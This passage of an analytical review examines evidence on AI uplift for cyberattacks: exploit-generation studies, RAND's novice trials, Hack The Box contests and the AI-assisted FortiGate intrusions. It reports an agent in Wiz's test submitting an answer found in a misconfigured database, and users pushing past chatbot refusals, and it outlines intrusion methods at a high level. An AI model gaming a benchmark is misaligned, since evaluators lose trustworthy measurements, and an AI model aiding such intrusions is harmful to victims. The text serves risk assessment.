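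Fang and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. TechSpot's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself*, whose headline should say one-day, reported that GPT-4 needed the full CVE description and further information from its links. If so, the agent did depend on outside material, although the links could have led to explanations as well as exploit code.

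A follow-up by an overlapping team two months later comes closest to an answer. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) built a planning agent that sends out specialist agents, each expert in one type of attack, and tested the system on 14 web vulnerabilities without giving it the CVE descriptions. They manually ensured that the agents did not search for the vulnerabilities online. The team of agents exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities within five tries, about twice the rate of a single GPT-4 agent also working without the descriptions.

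Zhu and colleagues also ran the original agent with the description, and it exploited roughly three-quarters of the 14 vulnerabilities. If that agent could not search the web either, this result would fill the empty cell in the top row and largely answer Rohlf. But they mention the search ban only for the new specialist agents, and they identify the original agent only as the one from the earlier paper, which had a search tool. They do not mention Rohlf's article.

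A flaw in the ticketing software alf.io appears in both papers and shows how much one piece of information can matter. According to Rohlf, the exploit seems to consist of requesting a particular web address and reading a secret key from the response. The original agent succeeded, but the later team of agents, working without the description or a search, failed because nothing on the website mentioned the address. Fang and colleagues do not report whether their agent got the address from the description or from a search result.

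### What the agent saved

Fang and colleagues also argued that their agent was cheaper than a person. An average run cost $3.52 and 40% of runs succeeded, which gives $3.52 / 0.40 = $8.80 per exploit. They estimated that an expert would cost $25, for 30 minutes at $50 an hour, which made the agent 2.8 times cheaper. They did not time any experts, and their figures draw on rough estimates from the group's previous paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024).

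Thirty minutes is a long time to copy a few lines of code from a page that Google lists first. The expert's cost equals the agent's when:

expert's time = $8.80 / $50 per hour = 0.176 hours, or about 10.6 minutes

If public code lets the expert finish faster than that, the expert is cheaper. At five minutes per vulnerability, for example, the expert costs $4.17, less than half as much as the agent. Suppose the 11 vulnerabilities with public exploits take five minutes each and the other four take the full 30. The average is (11 × 5 + 4 × 30) / 15, or about 11.7 minutes, which costs $9.72. With these invented times, the agent's cost advantage shrinks from 65% to about 9%.

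The agent's cost figure also excludes the labour of the researchers, who checked by hand whether each attack had succeeded. If a check takes an expert five minutes, it adds $4.17 to each run and raises the cost per exploit to about $19. An attacker could avoid some of this cost by skipping the check when success is obvious or by automating it.

The correction mattered more in 2024 than it does now. Zhu and colleagues expected a comparable agent to become three to six times cheaper within one or two years. The $8.80 cost per exploit would then fall to between $1.47 and $2.93, and the expert would have to finish in about two to three and a half minutes to match it. Cost per exploit also doesn't reflect how many exploits can be attempted at once. One expert would need more than 17 hours for a hundred exploits at 10.6 minutes each, while a hundred agents could work at the same time.

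The original comparison is more convincing for vulnerabilities without public code. Zhu and colleagues estimated that a successful exploit cost $24.40 with their team of agents and $75 with an expert who spends an hour and a half exploring a website. Without exploit code to copy, the expert would have to finish in under half an hour to be cheaper. These too are rough estimates that exclude the other costs of a real attack.

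### Experiments that changed what the agent could see

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examined how dangerous gpt-oss, a model that anyone would be able to download, could become in the hands of a skilled attacker. For the cybersecurity part, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges (security puzzles whose solution is a hidden piece of text) and gave it a terminal and a browser. They did not report cyber scores both with and without browsing, which would have tested the effect of search directly.

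Wallace and colleagues reported that the model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and that browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. These figures are weak evidence about public exploit code, because the researchers had blocked the websites they could identify that held solutions or source code for the challenges, to stop the model from cheating. An attacker would search mainly to find those solutions. The 4% reflects how useful the rest of the web was to a model that also struggled with basic tool use.

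Two other teams ran more useful comparisons by withholding information from the same agents. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, built CVE-GENIE, a group of agents running on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. It rebuilds the vulnerable software from its source code, writes an exploit and writes a test to confirm that the exploit works. They chose 15 vulnerabilities that the system could reproduce reliably with full information, then gave it up to three tries at each with parts of that information removed:

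- With everything, it reproduced 15.
- Without the security advisories and the exploit code in them, it reproduced 11.
- Without the patch, it reproduced 10.
- With only the CVE description, it reproduced 9.

The last condition is close to the test Rohlf asked for, though with newer models and access to the software's source code. The 60% success rate shows that a 2025 system could often succeed without any published exploit. However, the 15 cases were easy, and the system had already succeeded on all of them, so its score could only fall. Most of the failures without advisories came from setting up the software and checking the result, not from writing the exploit. An attacker whose target is already running can skip the setup, so withholding exploit code alone might have hindered such an attacker less than the drop from 15 to 11 suggests.

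One of their cases shows how hard it is to remove a public exploit completely. When the agents no longer had the advisory for a flaw in sqlparse, a Python package, they turned to the patch, which included a test to check that the flaw did not return. The test closely resembled the published exploit, and the agents built a working attack from it in nine minutes for $0.67. With only the description, they needed two attempts, 20 minutes and $4.50.

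Ullah and colleagues also ran the system on 841 vulnerabilities with whatever information was available. It reproduced 428, of which 231 had no proof-of-concept code. Totalling their figures for the 25 most common types of flaw gives a success rate of 56% with proof-of-concept code and 43% without it. The gap is only weak evidence that the code helped, because vulnerabilities with published exploits may be easier to reproduce for other reasons.

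The cleanest comparison comes from *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, September 2026), which tested 11 combinations of agent software and model on flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels, the core of each operating system. Every agent received the vulnerability description and the patch, with web search disabled. In one condition, it also received a reference proof of concept. The 45 tasks covered 40 CVEs, and each required the agent to build one component of an attack, such as the ability to write a chosen value to a chosen place in memory. The targets changed for every run, so replaying old code unaltered would not work.

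Across all combinations, success rose from 37 of 495 attempts (7.5%) without the reference code to 113 of 495 (22.8%) with it. The gain depended heavily on the model. The last column of the table gives the net gain as a share of the tasks the agent failed without the code.

| Agent and model | Without code | With code | Gain | Gain as share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 15 of 45 | 31 of 45 | 16 | 53% |
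| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 17 | 45% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 6 of 45 | 19 of 45 | 13 | 33% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 0 | 0% |

The weakest model in the table could not use the code, much like the nine models that scored zero in 2024. The stronger models converted a larger share of their failures into successes, so the rescue rate was not constant, contrary to the assumption in the invented example with three arms. On the Linux tasks alone, though, Opus gained nine successes to Sonnet's 12, because Opus already solved 14 of the 25 without help and had less room to improve. Public code seems to add most for a model that can adapt it but cannot yet succeed without it.

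These results support part of each side's case. Reference code more than doubled the success of the best combination, so a score from an agent with access to public exploits, like the 87% in 2024, is weak evidence of what the model can do alone. Even with the code, the agents failed in 382 of 495 attempts. Without it, they could often trigger the flaw but not control the result. Opus had at least reached the flaw in seven of its 11 Linux failures. Adapting existing material to a new target was itself difficult, and the models differed widely in how well they did it.

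The size of the effect is less certain. Each combination had one run per task, and when Jang and colleagues repeated the Linux tests five times for GPT-5.4 with the code, its score ranged from 8 to 13 out of 25. Nearly all the vulnerabilities were also old enough that the models could have memorised exploits for them, which would make the measured gain too small.

Jang and colleagues also gave each agent the reference code. An agent that had to find a genuine exploit on GitHub itself might gain less.

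## RAND's tests of novices with chatbots and of an agent alone

Jang and colleagues compared the same agents with and without exploit code, but measuring what AI adds to a person's abilities requires comparing people with and without AI. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, did this for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. In RAND's trial, 2025 chatbots gave participants little measurable help. A few months later, RAND's researchers gave a newer AI agent the same challenges, and it solved all of them.

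### The randomised trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 people who attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use AI tools and half to work without them. The challenges covered network operations, operating system attacks, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of tasks that together make up a complete attack, and some chains were much harder than others.

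The participants included novices and "technical" people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The AI group's models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The group used them as chatbots, so its members had to carry out the attack themselves, and they had eight hours to do it.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this kind of research a human uplift study, and write that such studies increasingly inform decisions about governing and releasing frontier models. What RAND's test of novices shows about counterfactual uplift depends on what the control group could use. In their summary, Aguirre and colleagues say only that this group had no AI access. They don't specify whether its members had search engines or public exploit code.

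If the group without AI had both, it matches arm A of the three-arm design. If it had neither, the gap between the groups also includes whatever its members could have found with an ordinary search, so it overstates what AI adds. A group without AI is also hard to arrange, because some search engines now answer with AI-generated summaries. The trial cannot isolate the effect of retrieval either, because it has only two groups.

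### Why a gain of 18 points may be chance

Novices with AI completed the easiest chain at a rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it. For technical participants, the gain was 5 points. Aguirre and colleagues report that their estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, so differences of that size could plausibly have arisen by chance.

An 18-point gain sounds too large to dismiss, but the groups were small. Half of 157 is about 78 people. If half of those were novices, each arm had about 40 of them. Suppose that 30% of the novices without AI completed the chain and 48% of those with it did (both rates are invented, to match the 18-point gap). Then:

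standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 40) = 0.107

95% confidence interval = 0.18 ± 1.96 × 0.107, or about −3 to +39 points

The data are consistent with anything from a slight loss from using AI to a gain that more than doubled the success rate. In a trial of this size, a gap must be about 21 percentage points to be statistically significant. If AI really added 18 points, the trial would have had less than a 40% chance of detecting it. To have the usual 80% chance, it would have needed about 110 novices per arm.

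The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is even weaker because it depends on the difference between two uncertain gains. If the technical arms also had 40 people each, with success rates of 60% and 65%, the novices gained 13 percentage points more, with an interval from about −17 to +43. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve on an easy chain.

The results are clearer for the harder chains, which almost nobody completed, with or without AI. If chatbots had raised the success rate from near zero to 18%, about seven of 40 novices would have finished, and the chance of seeing one or none would have been below 1%. The trial therefore shows that chatbots did not make the hard chains achievable for most people, though it was too small to settle whether they helped on the easy one.

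### Where the chatbots helped

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than simply improving their performance on every task. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) describes a similar effect in a small case study of novice hacking practice, where an AI agent lowered the initial barrier by providing an overview, structure and guidance.

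Help with only the beginning of an attack has a limited effect on the chance of completing it. Suppose an attack has four steps and a novice has a 75% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all four is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. If AI makes the first step certain and changes nothing else, that rises to 0.75³, or about 42%. If it instead raises the chance for every step to 90%, the overall chance is about 66%. Motivation also matters, because someone who would have given up may keep going long enough to learn the later steps. For this reason, Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. They also advise companies to keep patching known vulnerabilities.

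Among people who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. Neither figure was statistically significant. If the 2.2 figure is right, some of the gain in completions could come from the eight-hour limit, because a novice who needed up to about 17 hours without AI could finish in time with it.

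Safeguards probably reduced the measured benefit. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a query, and 40% of those people, or 16 participants, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore tested chatbots roughly as the public could use them. A criminal with a model that never refused might have wasted less time.

### Other tests of novices

An earlier trial by Meta had a similar outcome and a clearer baseline. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) tested 31 experts and 31 non-experts on hacking challenges with and without Meta's Llama 3 405B chatbot. Everyone had a search engine in both stages. The researchers found no significant increase in success and only marginal benefits for novices, but success rates varied so much between people that the test could have detected only a large effect.

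A later study that also had an explicit baseline did find a significant gain. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight tasks. Some used code that language models had generated, while others had only the internet. Those with the code progressed 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better on seven of the eight tasks.

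Che and colleagues may have found an effect with a quarter as many people as RAND's study because they counted steps. A novice who completes three steps instead of two raises the average but not the number of people who complete a whole attack. Their result fits RAND's finding that early progress mostly didn't lead to completed chains.

This result isn't firm, however. In a second analysis, which compared the groups task by task, a randomly chosen person with the code had a 59% chance of doing better than one without it. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes the 50% that would mean no effect. With only eight tasks, that analysis could easily miss a real gain.

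Che and colleagues also report that weaker performers benefited most, with those below the 60th percentile closing an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that may be regression to the mean, since people who do badly in one round tend to do better in the next anyway. The results of all three studies suggest that novices gain more than stronger participants, but none of the studies establishes this.

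### The same challenges with an agent

In the spring of 2026, RAND's researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can write programs and run them on the user's computer. Using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). At the $50 an hour that Fang and colleagues assumed for an expert, $20 would pay for 24 minutes of work.

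The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. With only this help, the agent completed chains that had been too hard for nearly all the human participants, including technical people who had a chatbot and a full working day.

"Script kiddies", a dismissive name for attackers who run other people's exploits without understanding them, used to depend on a more skilled programmer to prepare the code. Claude Code can now write and run it on demand, so Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already. The remaining obstacle is installing the agent, which a chatbot can help with.

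How much difference this makes depends on what public code already exists for a vulnerability, and RAND's test does not separate vulnerabilities that have public exploit code from those that don't. Sperisen and colleagues do not say in their summary whether public exploits existed for the targets or whether the agent looked for any.

RAND's harder chains were beyond most of its participants, but they were much easier than the hardest things an attacker might want to do. Opus 4.6 solved all of RAND's challenges, yet it failed nearly a third of Jang and colleagues' kernel tasks even with a reference exploit.

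Real intrusions support the claim about novices. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported in June that a beginner had used two coding agents to breach 14 companies, though he left serious flaws in his own work. An attacker with limited skills also carried out the FortiGate intrusions of early 2026.

### What changed between the two tests

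The retest had no randomised control group, but this matters less for the harder chains than for the easiest one, which some people could complete without AI. Participants without AI almost never completed the harder chains in the trial, and there is no reason to think that such people became much better at hacking by April 2026. The jump from almost no successes to a solution for every challenge is too large for differences between groups of participants to explain.

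The comparison is also uncertain because it is unclear what resources the trial's control group could use. If they had search engines and public exploit code and still failed, the agent added a great deal to what was already available. If they had neither, some of them might have succeeded with the right Metasploit module.

RAND's researchers also knew the challenges and could recognise a hung process or a correct answer, whereas a novice might stop an agent that was making progress, or believe one that wrongly reported success. A trial in which randomly chosen novices ran the agent would show how much such mistakes lower the success rate. Given how little intervention the agent needed, the effect is probably small on these challenges.

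RAND changed the models and the way people used them at the same time, so the two tests cannot show which mattered more. There is evidence from elsewhere that both did:

- **Newer models:** AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the same simulated networks, and the newer ones got further.
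- **Use as an agent:** The security company Wiz tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as agents on ten challenges modelled on real vulnerabilities. The last two were also in RAND's trial. According to SC Media, the agents solved nine of the ten.

Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* adds that the agents did worse when the researchers gave them less direction. The challenges differed from RAND's, so the nine solutions cannot be compared directly with the human participants' failures. But they suggest that RAND's participants left much of their models' ability unused. A novice using a chatbot has to copy out commands, run them, notice what went wrong and describe it, and can make a mistake at every stage, whereas an agent sees the error message directly.

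Results from a 2025 student hacking contest suggest the same. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) compares the contest's human-in-the-loop, autonomous and hybrid entries. The autonomous and hybrid entries completed more of the challenges that required repeated testing and tool use.

Attackers now have both better models and better ways of using them, so how much each contributed to the improvement makes little difference when judging the current danger. It does matter when interpreting older trials, because a study that gave people only a chatbot may have underestimated how much the same model could have helped them as an agent, even at the time.

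### An agent that used another agent's work

During the retest, one model built on progress another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues call this a piggy-back attack. They warn that if a company only partly repairs a compromised system, a later agent may get in faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest. It could also become harder to work out who did what.

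The later attacker here uses an earlier attacker's work, as happens on a larger scale with public exploit code, but finds it on the victim's own system. A human intruder can also use such leftovers, but first has to notice them and understand what they are for. One observation does not show how often agents use them.

It also means that the second model's time and cost on that target in the retest do not measure what it would have needed on a fresh system. SC Media reports a comparable problem in Wiz's test, where one agent found the answer in a misconfigured database in the testing environment and submitted it. That counts as cheating in a benchmark, but a real attacker would readily use it. Researchers have to reset the target between runs if they want to measure exploitation skill, but they may prefer to leave some traces of earlier runs in place if they want to predict real attacks.

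### Targets that don't fight back

No defender was watching RAND's targets, so an agent could fail repeatedly without being caught. On a monitored network, each failure may reveal the agent. With a hypothetical 5% chance of detection per attempt, an agent that needs 20 attempts has only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finishing undetected. A method that always works on an unmonitored target could therefore usually fail when a defender is watching. A novice is also less likely than an expert to notice that the agent's activity is too conspicuous.

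Sperisen and colleagues accept this limitation and call for tests with defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They concede that such tests cost more and depend on how good the defenders are. Defenders may also use AI, which a test of attackers alone leaves out.

However, many real systems are unmonitored, and an attacker who doesn't care which organisation to hit can concentrate on those. RAND's passive targets are fairly realistic for that kind of attack. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten professionals and seven agents look for vulnerabilities on a live university network of about 8,000 machines, and their own agent placed second overall. By December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported that two models, with their safeguards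 disabled, had broken into a better-protected simulated network without human help.

### Hack The Box's contest

In March 2026, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and sells cybersecurity training, published a comparison that seems to contradict the idea that novices gain most from AI. Its figures are more mixed than IT Brief New Zealand's headline, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026).

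Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest with 36 challenges, held in November 2025. The table shows how many times higher the AI teams' solve rate was, and how much faster they were on the challenges they solved.

| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI relative to human-only | Speed gain with AI |
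|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | Not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

AI gave the strongest teams the largest gain in speed but the smallest advantage in challenges solved. The pattern in challenges solved agrees with RAND's tentative finding about novices. The headline about hindering rookies is based on another Hack The Box finding, that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams. The company attributes this to unproductive loops that those teams lacked the skill to break. SC Media's account of the Wiz test also says that agents kept repeating a method after it had failed, while people were better at changing course.

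Another explanation is that AI allowed more of the weak teams to finish. Suppose two weak teams without AI solve a challenge in one hour and three hours, and a third gives up. The median time is two hours. With AI, the first two take the same time as before, but the third now succeeds after six hours, and the median rises to three. The AI teams look 50% slower, although AI slowed nobody down. RAND's figure of 2.2 may be too low for the same reason, if AI helped slower novices finish who would otherwise have failed.

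### How much the contest can show

The 3.2 figure depends partly on which teams are counted. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human-only teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7. But 517 of the 958 human-only teams attempted at least one challenge and solved none, compared with 33 of the 120 AI teams. Including these teams lowers the solve rates to about 20% and 7% and raises the ratio to 2.7. Most of the remaining gap between 2.7 and 3.2 probably comes from Hack The Box's method, which calculates a ratio for each challenge and then averages the ratios. If 6% of AI teams and 1% of human-only teams solve a difficult challenge, that counts as a sixfold advantage, although the difference is only 5 percentage points.

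A finding can reverse depending on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. On the "very easy" challenges, the AI teams' solve rate was 42.6% against 19.1%, which is 2.2 times as high and a gain of 23.5 points. On the "easy" ones, it was 20.1% against 5.9%, which is 3.4 times as high but a gain of only 14.2 points. Hack The Box's ratios therefore can't be compared directly with RAND's percentage points.

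A larger problem is that Hack The Box sorted teams by their contest ranking, whereas skill in RAND's trial meant the participants' own skill. A team of beginners with an excellent agent could finish in the top 5% and count as elite. The gain in speed at the top may therefore come partly from better agents rather than from experts using the same agent better. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group separately, the elite AI tier had only six teams.

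The contest also did not randomly assign teams to use AI, so the people who entered with an agent may have been more skilled or more committed from the start. The many human-only teams that solved nothing probably included casual entrants. Hack The Box has a commercial interest in the message that companies still need to train their staff. For these reasons, RAND's trial is the better guide to whether chatbots caused an improvement, despite its small groups. The contest is more useful as evidence about supervising agents, which RAND's human participants never did.

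### Who gains most from an agent

An agent can replace a person's skill on some tasks but still need it on others. Suppose an agent working alone succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones. On the easy tasks, a novice who could already do 30% gains 65 percentage points by using the agent, while an expert who could already do 90% gains 5. On the hard tasks, the novice's success rate rises from zero to 5%. An expert who notices that the agent is stuck and suggests a different approach might go from 20% to 50%.

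These invented rates show how novices could gain most in one study and experts in another. Supervision mattered in Hack The Box's contest because the agents of November 2025 often could not finish alone. Every AI team failed the same three of the 36 challenges. The best AI team solved 32, and the best human-only team solved all 36. By April 2026, an agent could complete RAND's harder chains with almost no help. Novices and technical participants had both failed at those chains, so both now stood to gain about equally, and skill made little difference to the outcome.

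If agents keep improving, there will be more tasks where the operator's skill hardly matters. Hack The Box's later contests may already show some of this. *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that two teams solved every challenge in the company's 2024 business contest, three did in 2025 and 15 did in 2026. The number and mix of challenges changed over those years, and the counts alone do not show how much of the increase came from AI.

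## The FortiGate intrusions of early 2026

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker of limited skill used commercial AI models to help break into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. FortiGate devices are firewalls made by Fortinet, and many organisations also use them to give staff remote access to internal networks. The attacker got in through weak passwords but mostly failed to exploit known vulnerabilities deeper inside the victims' networks.

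### The campaign

Amazon Web Services (AWS) published the main account, *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, in February 2026. The attacker had left attack plans, victims' data and source code on a publicly accessible server, so AWS could study the methods in unusual detail. It concluded that the attacker was probably one person or a small group with low to medium skill, seeking money. It knew of no link to a state-sponsored group, whereas the 2025 campaign run with Claude Code was linked to one.

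The attacker scanned the Internet for FortiGate administration pages and tried commonly reused passwords. The devices lacked multi-factor authentication, and AWS saw no exploitation of FortiGate vulnerabilities. Each compromised device held a configuration file containing passwords and details of the internal network. The attacker used these to enter some victims' networks, copied complete databases of account credentials from several, and targeted backup servers, possibly in preparation for ransomware.

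A separate investigation of what appears to be the same campaign found that the exposed server held more than 1,400 files, including exploit code, according to CyberInsider. In an intrusion at an industrial gas company, the attacker probably used two scripts tied to a FortiGate flaw catalogued in 2019 to decrypt passwords in a stolen configuration file. A known vulnerability therefore seems to have helped, but only after the attacker had logged in. The scripts worked on a file the attacker already had, so a closed port or an alert defender could not have stopped them.

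The server's logs also show that one automated run processed 2,516 targets in 106 countries. Dividing 600 by 2,516 does not give a success rate, because the two figures come from different investigations and count different things. The run started from configurations the attacker already held, so it does not measure how often the password guessing worked.

### What the AI and the open-source tools each supplied

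Free, existing tools did most of the technical work inside the networks. One of them was Meterpreter, a Metasploit payload for controlling a compromised machine. AI mainly supplied plans and the software that connected the tools.

| Stage | Existing means | What AI added |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Reused passwords | Scripts to run mass scans and collect the results |
| Reading stolen configurations | Probably the flaw from 2019 | Scripts to extract and organise passwords |
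| Mapping internal networks | Open-source scanners | A program to run the scanners and rank targets |
| Spreading through the network | Meterpreter and other open-source tools | Step-by-step plans, and an agent with permission to run some tools |

The plans included estimates of how long each step would take and how likely it was to succeed. The attacker used models from at least two companies, one for most of the work and another for help when stuck inside a particular network. In one case, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach the remaining systems.

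AWS identified much of the code as AI-generated, based on signs such as comments that merely repeated function names. The code was good enough for the attacker's purpose but broke in unusual situations.

The attacker also improved quickly. *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the attacker was using HexStrike, a free program that connects language models to hacking tools. Within eight weeks they had replaced it with their own system, which sent data about each network to models such as DeepSeek and Claude and received attack plans in return. They had also set up an AI coding agent to run certain hacking tools without asking for approval each time, but that setting doesn't show how much of the campaign the agent carried out.

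### Why known exploits failed

The attacker's notes mention several known vulnerabilities, with CVE numbers from 2019, 2023 and 2024. These flaws had been public for more than a year, and the attacker had exploit code and AI models to help use it. Yet AWS found that the attacker "largely failed" at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. According to the notes, some targets were patched, some had closed the necessary ports and some ran unaffected versions. AWS adds that the attacker could not compile custom exploits (turn their source code into working programs), debug failed attempts or find another approach when a standard one failed.

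A more capable agent would remove some of these obstacles but not others.

If the target is patched, a better agent could only notice this sooner and look for a different flaw, perhaps an unknown one. It would then no longer be relying on the same public exploit.

Ports are the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections, and an exploit cannot reach software behind a closed one. This obstacle is less permanent, because a system that is unreachable from one machine may be reachable from another. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Italy's cybersecurity agency has since seen agents use a compromised machine to reach systems with no direct Internet connection.

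In the version mismatches AWS describes, the target's version never contained the flaw, so a better agent could only avoid wasting the attempt. If the flaw is present but the exploit was written for a different version, an agent may be able to adapt the exploit. That case is closer to Jang and colleagues' kernel tasks, most of which the best agent completed when it had reference code.

Compilation and debugging errors are the easiest for a better agent to fix because they arise on the attacker's side. Even a 2024 chatbot solved a compiler problem for participants in Dang and colleagues' study. A few months after the FortiGate campaign, RAND's agent finished its challenges with almost no human help. But every challenge had a solution, and many of the FortiGate attacker's targets may not have been exploitable.

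AWS does not say how many failures were of each type, and the attacker's notes may be unreliable. The attacker may have concluded that a target was patched when the exploit code was broken, in which case a better agent could have succeeded more often than the notes suggest.

Even if the notes are accurate, the share of failures that a better agent could remove is a poor guide to how many more break-ins it could achieve. In an invented example, an attacker tries an exploit on 100 systems, of which 10 are vulnerable, and succeeds on two. Of the 98 failures, 90 occur because the target is not vulnerable and eight because of the attacker. A perfect agent would remove only those eight, about 8% of the failures, but would raise successful attacks from two to 10.

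Speed multiplies the gain. If the agent also lets the attacker try 1,000 similar systems instead of 100, successes rise to 100, or 50 times the original figure, even though nine in ten attempts still fail.

An organisation that patches everything is still safe from the exploit in this example. AWS reports that the attacker described one victim's key systems as "well-protected" and tended to move on from difficult targets. But one patched server does not protect a whole network. If a network has 30 machines and each has a 3% chance of an exploitable flaw, the chance that at least one is exploitable is:

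1 − 0.97³⁰ = 60%

This invented example treats the machines as independent, but an organisation that patches one machine promptly probably patches the others too. An agent can still check every machine more patiently than most people would.

Attackers' agents appear to have become more adaptable during 2026. In November, Italy's cyber incident response team reported agents that combined minor vulnerabilities into longer attacks and wrote malicious code on the spot to evade security software (The Hacker News, *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI*, 2026). The FortiGate attacker's inability to change course may therefore be a poor guide to what a similar person could do now. In October, the security company CrowdStrike warned that low-skilled hackers would probably become much more dangerous over the next 12 months (Geller, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed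 instructions*, 2026).

### Whether AI lowered the barrier

AWS concludes that the campaign's scale would previously have required "a significantly larger and more skilled team". This is an expert judgement. AWS does not compare the campaign with a similar one run without AI, or estimate what this attacker could have done without AI.

The number of people the campaign would have needed without AI depends on how long the work takes by hand. If a person needs 30 minutes to read a stolen configuration, connect to the network and map it, the 2,516 targets in the server log would take 1,258 hours. That would occupy four people for eight hours every day of the 39-day campaign. If each target takes 10 minutes, the total falls to about 419 hours, which one person could manage by working 11 hours a day.

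A competent programmer would automate this work, though, and might have been able to write enough software to run the campaign alone without AI. AI may therefore have replaced a programmer's skill more than it replaced a large team. That would still be capability uplift for this attacker, although the same help would mainly save time for a skilled programmer.

AWS also points to the number and variety of the attacker's custom tools, which it says would normally indicate a well-resourced development team. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because AI makes it easy to produce scripts and dashboards whether or not an attack needs them. The attacker got in through weak passwords, so an attacker without AI might have written far less code and still got into many of the same devices. Nick Harris, a security chief quoted by Williams, calls the campaign "standard automation via custom tooling",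 but he also thinks AI is lowering the skill that such attacks require.

The best evidence for AWS's conclusion is the attacker's uneven performance. They ran a large automated operation and took over several organisations' account systems, yet could not compile an exploit. Someone able to build the software for this operation unaided would probably not have been stopped by a compilation problem. This suggests that AI did work the attacker could not have done. It does not show how many of the 600 break-ins depended on that work, because logging in with a weak password is much easier than adapting an exploit.

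The attacker may not be typical either. AWS learned so much because this person left plans and stolen data unprotected on a public server. More careful attackers using the same models would leave less evidence and might also be better at fixing failed exploits.

The campaign suggests that AI added little to what attackers could do with public exploit code in early 2026. The attacker had models, exploit code and access to real networks, but still got little from known vulnerabilities beyond the easy cases. The campaign's scale came mostly from passwords and automation.

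### The link to CyberStrikeAI

The attacker may also have had CyberStrikeAI, another free AI tool, which connects language models to more than 100 existing security tools. It can plan an attack, look up reference material, run the tools and display the results. A developer in China put it on GitHub in November 2025, so anyone could use the kind of software the FortiGate attacker was building.

*Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, by the Internet traffic monitoring company Team Cymru, links the tool to the campaign through a server that AWS had identified as the attacker's. The server displayed CyberStrikeAI's identifying text, and Team Cymru observed traffic between it and FortiGate devices. The attacker had therefore probably installed the tool.

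The Hacker News (2026) went further and reported that the attacker had used CyberStrikeAI "to execute the attacks". Team Cymru's evidence does not establish that, because other software on the same server could have produced the traffic. Team Cymru last saw the tool on that server on 30 January, 19 days before the campaign ended. AWS does not mention CyberStrikeAI, and Williams and CyberInsider attribute the automation to the attacker's own programs. The attacker may have used the tool for some of the scanning, experimented with it or taken ideas from it for those programs.

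CyberStrikeAI was not yet widely used. Team Cymru found 21 Internet addresses running it between 20 January and 26 February, mostly in China, Singapore and Hong Kong. Some may have belonged to researchers or legitimate testers.

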